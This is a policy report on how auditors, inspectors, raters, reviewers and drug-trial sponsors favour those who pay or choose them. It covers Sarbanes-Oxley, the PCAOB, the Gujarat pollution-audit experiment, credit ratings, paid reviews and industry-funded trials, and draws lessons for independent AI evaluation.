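None of these studies can settle whether the fees changed the audits. Companies choose how much consulting to buy, and those that buy a lot differ from others in many ways. A company that has just taken over a competitor needs more advice and also has messier accounts, so high consulting fees and messy accounts would go together even if every auditor were honest. An auditor might also learn something from its consulting that improves the audit, which could hide a loss of independence. The studies also measure what a client paid that year, whereas an auditor may care more about what it hopes to earn later,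 as Andersen's partners did when they thought about the $100 million they hoped to earn rather than the $52 million they already had.

Comparing audits before and after Sarbanes-Oxley can't isolate the effect of the independence rules. The ban on certain non-audit services, the new audit committees and the PCAOB all arrived within a few years, just after a scandal had destroyed one of the largest firms and frightened the others. A better test would assign auditors or vary their pay at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, but no regulator seems to have tried this with the audits of listed companies.

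### Does rotation help?

A new auditor has no friendships to protect or past mistakes to hide, but it also doesn't know the company. Sarbanes-Oxley required a study of compulsory rotation of audit firms. The agency now called the Government Accountability Office carried it out and reported in 2003 that large audit firms expected rotation to raise first-year audit costs by more than 20 per cent. Most of the large firms and companies it surveyed also thought a new auditor would be more likely to miss something in the early years. They had an interest in saying so, since rotation would be expensive or inconvenient for them. The agency recommended waiting to see how the other reforms worked, and the United States never made rotation compulsory.

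Italy has required companies to change auditors periodically since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new auditors there worked more hours than usual in their first year but charged less, and made up for it with higher fees later. The quality of reported earnings seemed to be lower in the first three years after a change than in later years, which supports the objection that new auditors lack experience with the company.

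Rotating only the partner has better support. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese data on the corrections auditors demanded before companies published their accounts, which outsiders normally can't see. Auditors demanded more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The new partner brings a fresh view, and the departing one presumably takes more care because a colleague will soon go through the same files. If so, rotation works partly as a back-check on the departing partner's work. The firm also keeps its knowledge of the client.

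The EU's mandatory rotation of audit firms is too recent to support definite conclusions. According to *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies*, companies that had kept the same auditor for at least 20 years when the regulation took effect could no longer renew from June 2020, and those with 11 to 20 years had until June 2023. The European Parliament's *EU Statutory Audit Reform* (2019) found more rivalry between the largest firms after the reform, along with higher audit costs and lower fees for non-audit services from existing auditors. Accountancy Europe's *Study on EU Statutory Audit Reform* reports that Professor Willekens, who presented the findings, stressed that they don't show whether the reform caused these changes. More rivalry and lower non-audit fees don't necessarily mean better audits.

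### What inspection changed

The evidence on inspection is stronger because inspections didn't start for every auditor at the same time. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used differences in when the PCAOB first inspected audit firms and when their clients' financial years ended. After inspections began, share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits and losses, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

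*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared non-US auditors of companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB could inspect some of these auditors but not others, because some governments refused to allow inspections. The auditors it could inspect gave more going-concern warnings and reported more serious weaknesses in companies' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways, but two different study designs point in the same direction.

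Inspection works less well if firms know which audits the inspectors will choose. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty after staff it had hired from the PCAOB obtained confidential lists of upcoming inspections, and KPMG personnel used the lists to revise audit files. Some of the people involved had previously inspected KPMG, which is a good argument for a cooling-off period for inspectors as well.

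The PCAOB's most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. This means that the auditor didn't have enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed. The accounts may still have been correct, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* gives these counts for the six largest American firms:

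| Firm | Deficient audits, 2024 inspections | Deficient audits, 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| Ernst & Young | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| BDO | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

The combined rate for the first four, known as the Big Four, fell from 20 to 8 per cent in one year. It had been 12 per cent in 2020 and 26 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. The rate across all firms inspected in 2024 was 39 per cent.

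Audits may have improved. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that the drop in the deficiency rate is suspiciously large, since the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. Firms can ask the board to remove findings from a draft report, and these discussions are secret. The PCAOB also chooses most audits by risk, so a different selection could change the rate. The post concedes that its suspicions are speculative. Even so, the deficiency rate is hard to use as evidence of better auditing, because outsiders cannot tell how strict the inspectors were.

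### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB as part of a large tax bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure broke budget rules, according to NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society. The SEC then replaced most of the board. The PCAOB's disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, and penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362 million for 2026, down 9.4 per cent, and cut its chair's pay by 52 per cent, CFO Dive reports.

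The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired Ernst & Young auditor who held several senior positions there, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Ernst & Young then showed the largest improvement of the Big Four, in a report dated two months after the earliest ones. There is no public evidence that Logothetis influenced the report, and the inspections covered the year before he took office. But it looks awkward for a body that judges others' independence, and the CLS post suggests that Congress ask whether former Big Four staff recused themselves from reports on their old firms.

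Some of the changes could make oversight stricter. Logothetis wants inspectors to focus on a firm's whole system of quality control instead of faults in single audits, and the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has said this might be tougher on firms. Prickett (2026) reported in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* that the board had created five specialist enforcement units in November. But Cohn (2026) reported in August, in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, that the board would close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

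The SEC is also reviewing its independence rules. In Ho (2026), *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, Hohl denies any plan to weaken them but repeats one company's complaint that the restrictions left it with no choice of auditor. Only a few firms can audit a large multinational, and some will already be selling it other services. The SEC could propose a rule in 2027 at the earliest, according to CAQ's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders*.

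The compulsory fee protects the PCAOB from the companies whose auditors it inspects, but not from the politicians and officials who control its budget and board. An inspector of AI evaluators could have the same weakness.

### What carries over to AI

The rules about shares, contingent fees and job negotiations could apply to AI evaluators with few changes, because they don't depend on what is being judged. Inspecting evaluators' work is also promising, and Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB for AI auditors. Firm rotation would be harder, because an evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems and few others could take over.

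A more basic difference is that financial auditors work to agreed accounting standards. These leave plenty of room for judgement, but a PCAOB inspector can compare an auditor's work with written rules about when to record revenue and how much evidence to gather. AI evaluators have no comparable standards for how hard to try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, or for how much risk is acceptable. If an inspector thought an AI evaluation had stopped too early, they would often have only another expert's opinion with which to challenge the evaluator's.

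Financial auditors also have much more power than AI evaluators to get the information they need. British law gives them a right of access to a company's books at all times. In the United States, a listed company must file audited accounts, and Sarbanes-Oxley forbids its officers to fraudulently mislead or coerce the auditor. AI evaluators usually get confidential material through private contracts, and outsiders can rarely see the terms, as Brundage and colleagues observe. An auditor who is denied access to the books can refuse to sign the audit report, which is a serious problem for a listed company. If an AI evaluator withdraws because it was denied access, the developer can usually release the model anyway.

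## What happens when inspectors are no longer chosen and paid by those they inspect?

Companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors, so we can't learn from audit reform what happens when somebody else chooses and pays them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers and the state's pollution regulator ran a two-year experiment on several hundred factories. Auditors told the truth far more often when the factories could neither choose nor pay them. The evidence from garages that test vehicle emissions, other factory audits and credit ratings is weaker, but it helps to separate the effect of choosing an inspector from the effect of paying one.

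### Gujarat's pollution audits

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat took the state to court for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring outside audits of the dirtier plants, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) from 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the later experiment. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

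The rules were strict on paper. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, a much tighter rotation rule than the European Union's for financial auditors. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, while proper testing at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. The board didn't trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review.

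The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor the researchers chose at random, who received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. That was nearly twice what plants in the old system said they paid on average. Engineering colleges checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings by visiting unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places.

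The fourth change came in the second year, when the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the back-checks received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. Auditors earned the same for an accurate report whether the plant was clean or dirty.

To judge the old system, the researchers also needed true readings from plants still under it. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to plants in both groups. Auditors under the old system didn't know that anyone might check them. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again at 408 plants, including many that had never filed an audit report.

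### What the back-checks found

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. In the back-checks, 59 per cent of plants were over the limit. Auditors reported 73 per cent of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of readings in the back-checks. They seem to have picked numbers low enough to pass but high enough to look real. They also gave some very clean plants readings just under the limit, probably because making up a number was cheaper than measuring one.

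Across all pollutants, about 56 per cent of back-check readings in the old system met the limits, while the share for auditors' readings was 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut this gap to about 5 points, a drop of 81 per cent. These are shares of readings, and plants had about seven readings each on average, so the gap doesn't mean that 29 per cent of plants received a wholly false report. Some false reporting continued in the new system, where auditors placed 39 per cent of particulate readings in the suspicious band, compared with 14 per cent of back-checks.

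Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant met its limit at a plant assigned to it than at one that had hired it. The new system therefore didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the audits ended. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the experiment, describes this as a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants. But nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the average difference also came from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most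 extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the board punished polluters. In more than 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board issued a closure notice or ordered the plant's power cut off. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases where the plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit, so a slightly dirty plant had little to fear from an honest report. An honest AI evaluation is likewise unlikely to change what a developer does if a bad result has no consequences for the developer.

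### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund, back-checks or accuracy pay, because all of them applied to every plant in the new system. The flat fee is another possible cause, since it covered the cost of a proper audit, while under the old system an honest auditor might have lost money on every visit.

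Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. A plant that can't choose its auditor can still pay the auditor on the side if nobody checks the work. Even with checks, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants choose them. This argument is plausible, but it comes from economic theory, not from the experiment's results.

Two results give clues about the effects of the separate parts. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, reported pollution in the new system rose sharply, by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Auditors may have become more careful to earn the bonus, but the researchers introduced it for everyone in the new system at once, so another change that year could have contributed. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants after a back-check at one of their clients, presumably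 because they realised they could be checked again.

Back-checks can strongly deter auditors from lying even if any given visit is fairly unlikely to be checked. If every visit has an independent 20 per cent chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents readings on ten visits has an 89 per cent chance of facing at least one. A back-check won't always prove that the auditor lied, but 89 per cent is well above the 12 per cent chance of detection at which shading became unprofitable for the hypothetical testing firm discussed earlier.

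Gujarat adopted the reform across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But as of 2019, the board had not introduced on-site back-checks, which would reveal whether these changes were working, and its officials were reviewing the reports at their desks. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". The experiment doesn't show how honest audits are with only random assignment and fixed fees.

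Similar reforms also can't be expected to improve AI evaluation by 80 per cent. Many of Gujarat's auditors were apparently inventing data, and there is no sign that METR or Apollo Research does this. An evaluator who favours a client but believes her own findings may respond less to back-checks than one who knows she is lying. About 30 per cent of the plants in each group also filed no audit report in a given year, even though they faced closure under the law. AI developers mostly take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, so a developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could decline.

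### Garages that compete for drivers

Many places license private garages to test whether cars pollute too much, and the driver chooses the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete on price. But a garage that failed a car risked losing the owner's repair business, which could be worth more than $2,000 a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return the following year.

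Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since 93 per cent of cars passed anyway, this meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed got through. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a power company, did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. Competition also had little effect on pass rates for newer cars, whose onboard computers made it harder for mechanics to hide faults. Both findings are consistent with garages cheating to keep customers.

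The effect of competition can be much larger where there was little of it before. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area. When the government let in another firm, the chance that an older car passed at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate on the emissions part of the test rose from about 90 to 95 per cent, so the stations rejected about half as many polluting cars. The increase was largest where one firm had previously had the area to itself. It also began at least two quarters before the rival opened, perhaps because the existing firm wanted to become known for easy passes.

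Barahona and colleagues think this explains the tiny effect in New York. Most garages there already had plenty of competitors, so one more made little difference. When they applied Bennett and colleagues' method to Santiago, where many firms compete, they also found almost no effect, despite clear signs of cheating. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* gives some idea of how much cheating can occur in an established market. When one state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, too soon for most of their owners to have arranged repairs.

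These studies suggest that letting drivers choose their inspector can seriously damage inspections even when fees are fixed. New York's garages earned the same for a fail as for a pass. In Chilean areas with only one firm, drivers still paid the inspector, but they couldn't threaten to go elsewhere. Barahona and colleagues therefore suggest giving each area a single inspector, or assigning drivers to stations and charging them to switch.

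### Factory audits

Western brands often require their suppliers to follow rules on safety, pay and working hours, and use private auditors to check. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped by locked exits, weeks after auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, the auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations than when the brand paid (about 5.9 instead of 6.5). Because the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of payment than the garage studies do. Auditors also reported 4 per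 cent fewer violations when a member of their team had audited the factory before.

The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, so permanent differences between good and bad factories can't explain these results. But nobody assigned the payer at random, and a factory that has to pay might also prepare more carefully, leaving auditors fewer violations to find. Without back-checks, nobody knows how many violations each audit missed. Even if the whole 8 per cent is bias, it is much smaller than the bias in Gujarat, where plants could both choose and pay their auditors.

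### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies once earned their money from investors who subscribed to their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, and its main rival, S&P, followed in 1974. For those four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P, while both agencies rated many of the same bonds.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The increase averaged about 20 per cent of one rating category and saved an issuer around $51,000 a year in interest. It occurred only among bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

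That pattern makes an innocent explanation less likely. It is hard to see why better information from paying issuers, for example, would have raised S&P's ratings only where the conflict was greatest. Still, the evidence comes from one agency's change of business model, and the increase was modest.

Charging investors instead doesn't remove the conflict. A fund that already owns a bond would like it to have a high rating, while one betting against it would prefer a low rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants leaned towards ratings that suited the paying client's investment position, although the bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

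Long relationships with rating agencies may also help issuers. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer ties to an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. Investors apparently noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds.

The conflict became most notorious in the rating of mortgage-backed securities and the more complicated products built from them. A few investment banks brought the agencies a great deal of this business and could take it elsewhere. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang, who found that the team monitoring existing products at one agency judged them more accurately than the more commercially minded team that rated new ones. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. In 2008, New York's attorney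 general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree to charge upfront, so they would get some money even if a bank disliked their rating. The bank could still choose a different agency next time.

In May 2010, the US Senate voted for a more radical fix, Senator Al Franken's amendment to the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill, which would have created a board to decide which agency gave each new structured product its first rating. The banks would still have paid, but they could not have shopped around for that rating. Opponents argued that agencies guaranteed a share of the work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement.

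The final law dropped the board and instead required the SEC to study the idea and make rules if it thought them necessary. In a December 2012 report, SEC staff recommended a public discussion, which took place the next year, but the SEC did not then set up an assignment system. The plan lapsed because the law no longer required the SEC to carry it out, not because anyone had shown that it would fail.

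The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that issuer-paid ratings give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that higher-rated mortgage products defaulted less often than lower-rated ones even in the 2008 crisis. But ratings can rank products correctly and still understate the risk of all of them.

### Are assigned inspectors worse at the job?

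A developer might object that a random draw could send it an evaluator who doesn't understand its models. In Short and colleagues' data, a team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses found about one more violation per audit than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. The difference associated with who paid was smaller, at 0.6 violations. An assignment system that replaced skilled inspectors with poorly trained ones could therefore find fewer violations overall.

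Random assignment can be limited to qualified inspectors. The researchers in Gujarat used only firms that the regulator had already certified, and more of these firms volunteered than the experiment needed. But few organisations are qualified to evaluate AI, and choosing randomly among two or three of them may change little.

Familiarity with the inspected company is separate from general skill. Factory auditors who returned to the same site found fewer violations, so their familiarity didn't make up for whatever they overlooked or forgave. But familiarity probably matters more in AI evaluation, where learning a developer's systems can take months. When auditors need a long time to learn a client's operations, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years, which would preserve its knowledge without letting the client choose who does the audit.

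Inspectors with guaranteed work may also become lazy. Barahona and colleagues found that inspections in Chile became 26 per cent faster when another firm arrived, which could mean better service or less careful testing. They found no improvement in other aspects of service, such as cleanliness and closed inspection lanes. They also cite Californian data in which state inspectors, who had no customers to keep, rejected cars more than twice as often as private garages did, so a lack of competition doesn't seem to have made these inspectors less thorough.

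In Gujarat, though, auditors also faced back-checks, in which a second team repeated some of their readings, and in the second year they were paid less for inaccurate work. AI evaluation could copy this most easily for tests that a second team can repeat, such as whether a model can break into a particular computer network. A second team's opinion on whether a developer's safeguards are good enough can't be treated as the correct answer, so a bonus for accuracy could reward evaluators for guessing what the checker would say.

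## How far do paid reviews and sponsored trials favour the payer?

In Gujarat, researchers could pay auditors for accuracy because a second team could check their readings at the same chimney. Nobody can check an opinion about a hotel room that way, and people who pay for reviews often want praise more than accuracy. Some pay only for a favourable review, while others pay for any honest review or give free products to reviewers who know that more may follow. Like those who pay for any honest review, companies that sponsor drug trials pay whatever the trial finds, but the results still tend to favour the sponsor.

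### Paying for five stars

Some Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into these groups and followed about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. On an average day in 2020, they found about 23 groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. A shopper buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets her money back through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of products, the seller also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the shopper bought the product, Amazon labels her review a "Verified Purchase".

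The seller gets most of the refund back from Amazon as the proceeds of the sale, so a fake review costs little more than the product, taxes and fees. He and colleagues calculate how many extra genuine sales a bought review must bring in to pay for itself:

break-even sales = (1 − *m* + *t* + *f* + *c*) ÷ (*m* − *c*)

Here *m* is the seller's margin over production cost as a share of the price, *t* is sales tax (typically 6.56 per cent), *f* is PayPal's fee (typically 2.9 per cent) and *c* is Amazon's commission (typically 8 per cent). At these rates, a $25 product needs 2.4 extra sales if it costs $15 to make and 8.1 if it costs $20. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for cheaply made goods with high margins.

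After sellers started buying reviews, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and their average rating rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 stars. Compared with similar products whose sellers were not seen buying reviews, the rise was about 0.11 stars. Half of all competing products had ratings between 4.0 and 4.6, so even this small rise can move a product past many rivals. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20. Sellers cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so the researchers isolated the effect of the reviews by studying a period when Amazon suddenly deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the purge behaved like other sellers who bought reviews but benefited less from them, which showed that the reviews themselves increased sales.

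When sellers stopped paying for fake reviews, their products' ratings and sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, particularly for new products. Ratings should have stayed high if the fake reviews were helping good new products get noticed, as some economists have argued they could. Amazon eventually deleted about 43 per cent of these products' reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average, and the typical campaign to recruit reviewers lasted six days.

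### The American ban

In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, banned the trade in fake reviews. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* also restricts payment for real customers' opinions. A business may not offer an incentive for reviews "expressing a particular sentiment, whether positive or negative", even if it only implies the condition (Code of Federal Regulations, *Buying positive or negative consumer reviews*, 2024). It may still pay for reviews if it lets reviewers give their own opinions. According to BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Incentivized Reviews*, the FTC declined to require disclosure of every such payment in the rule because separate guidance deals with that.

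Enforcement started slowly, with FTC warning letters to ten unnamed companies on 22 December 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *Keeping it Real*, 2025). The FTC objected to practices such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family (KJK, *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement*, 2026) and threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In May 2026, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner under the rule (Inside Privacy, *Consumer Reviews Rule*, 2026). Minnesota filed a similar lawsuit. The FTC has also retreated in one case, cancelling its settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tools included one for generating reviews. DLA Piper (2025) calls that move exceptionally rare.

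Ten letters and a lawsuit are very little compared with the roughly 13,000 requests a day in the Facebook groups, even allowing for duplicates. Many of the sellers are also hard to reach. He and colleagues traced the sellers of some products through trademark records, and 84 per cent of those products came from sellers in China.

### Paying for any honest review

In *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, Cabral and Li (2012) sold identical USB memory sticks on eBay and offered some buyers a rebate of $1 or $2 for "honest feedback". They posted some sticks immediately and others two weeks late. After prompt delivery, all the feedback was positive, so the rebate could only affect how many buyers responded. The share of buyers who left feedback rose from 76 per cent with no rebate to 93 per cent with a $2 rebate.

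Late delivery gave buyers a reason to complain. Without a rebate, 5 of the 12 buyers who left feedback gave a negative or neutral rating. With a $1 rebate it was 3 of 12, and with $2 it was 1 of 11. With so few buyers, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between no rebate and $2 about 15 per cent of the time. However, an analysis of all 201 sales found that the $2 rebate significantly shifted feedback in the seller's favour. That rebate was generous, since the sticks sold for less than $4 on average.

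In the first round of sales, an assistant mistakenly paid the $1 rebate before buyers had left any feedback, so they had nothing more to gain by leaving it. Of the 60 sales in that round, some with a rebate and some without, 48 led to feedback, all of it positive. The totals were the same in the next round, when buyers had to leave feedback to get the money. The published version of *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* (2015) suggests that buyers were returning a favour. A seller can apparently buy some goodwill without asking for anything specific. Similarly, the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments favoured their clients when paid a flat fee.

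Airbnb ran a far larger experiment between 2014 and 2016, described in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022). The company randomly divided about 655,000 listings that had no reviews into two groups. Guests who hadn't written a review about a week after leaving got a reminder, and in one group the reminder offered a $25 coupon for a review of any kind. The share of guests who left a review rose from 24 to 37 per cent, and the average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41 stars.

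The $25 coupon needn't have made anyone harsher, because it persuaded some people with mediocre stays, who often don't bother to write reviews. If the guests who would have written reviews anyway gave the same ratings as before, the extra reviewers must have averaged about 4.28 stars. But the paid reviews were also more inflated in that guests who gave a certain number of stars in return for a coupon had had worse stays than unpaid guests who gave the same number. The paid guests may have rated more generously out of gratitude, or they may have taken less care.

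Fradkin and Holtz disclose that they worked for Airbnb during part of the research and have held stock that may be a material stake. They also thank two people for helping to get the paper approved, which suggests that Airbnb had some say over publication. But their findings were unflattering to the company. They guess that the programme cost roughly $250,000, and they detected no gain in nights sold or revenue.

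The conditions attached to a payment seem to matter more than whether there is one. A shopper who gets a refund only for five stars may not even open the box, so her review reveals almost nothing about the product. When any review earned the money, good or bad, some eBay buyers still complained and Airbnb's ratings went down. Who pays probably matters too. The seller under review paid in the eBay experiment, while in the other Airbnb itself paid, and it had less reason to care how any one host did. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. If it holds for AI evaluation, a flat fee from a central fund would be safer than the same fee from the developer.

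Evidence on free products is thinner. He and colleagues distinguish reviews of free products from fake reviews because the reviewer can criticise the product and usually discloses the gift. They mention concerns that such reviews are too favourable but don't measure the effect. A reviewer who criticises a free vacuum cleaner can keep it, but the seller may not send her another product. If sellers regularly drop their critics, reviewers are being rewarded for praise with future products, and the FTC might be able to treat praise as an implied condition of receiving them. An AI evaluator that relies on a developer for early access or free computing credits is in much the same position.

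### Sponsored drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the research network Cochrane, examined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review reports risk ratios, which show how many times as likely a result was in company-sponsored studies as in the others.

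Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 per cent of independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 per cent of sponsored studies did. The review found only four papers on harmful side effects, and their combined result was too uncertain to show a difference.

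The sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments about as fairly as the others did, and more often adequately hid who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results only 0.83 times as often, so some of the bias seems to enter when people write up the findings. Lundh and colleagues conclude that the standard checks for bias can't explain why sponsored studies report more favourable results. An AI evaluation could likewise follow every item on a methods checklist and still be slanted.

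More recent work shows a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Both figures may be higher than for industry-funded trials in general, because researchers may be more likely to cite favourable results.

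Not every field shows the effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgery, of which five found a link with sponsorship and six did not. In animal tests of statins, which lower cholesterol, independent researchers reported larger benefits than industry-funded ones, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. Perhaps companies want accurate results at that stage because misleading ones could lead them to waste money on human trials. AI developers may also be more honest in tests that guide their engineers than in those they publish at a launch. However, 18 of the 19 industry-funded statin studies still reached a favourable conclusion, compared with 21 of the 28 others.

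### How honest data can favour the sponsor

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues collected trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. They removed the drug names and doses from the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials and asked two doctors which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors agreed on every abstract, and judged that 27 of the 30 favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid. Heres and colleagues then read the full reports to find out how this could happen, and most of the explanations they found did not require false data.

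Dose may be one reason that sponsored drug trials favoured the payer. By the mid-1990s, research suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses only added side effects. Its manufacturer ran trials at 2 to 6 mg, while competitors consistently used more, in some cases up to 12 mg. Some trials also capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. In AI evaluation, the equivalent of dose is the effort testers put into getting good answers from a model. A developer could give its own model plenty of time to reason and carefully refined instructions, but run a competitor's model on default settings.

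A sponsor can also choose a weak competitor for the comparison. A drug company might pick an older drug that few doctors still prefer, and an AI developer might compare its best new model with a competitor's previous one. The choice of patients can be just as unfair. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were compared with it, but reports seldom stated whether the trials excluded patients whom it had already failed to help. Including them would have put risperidone at a disadvantage. A benchmark maker can similarly put a model at a disadvantage by keeping only the questions it got wrong.

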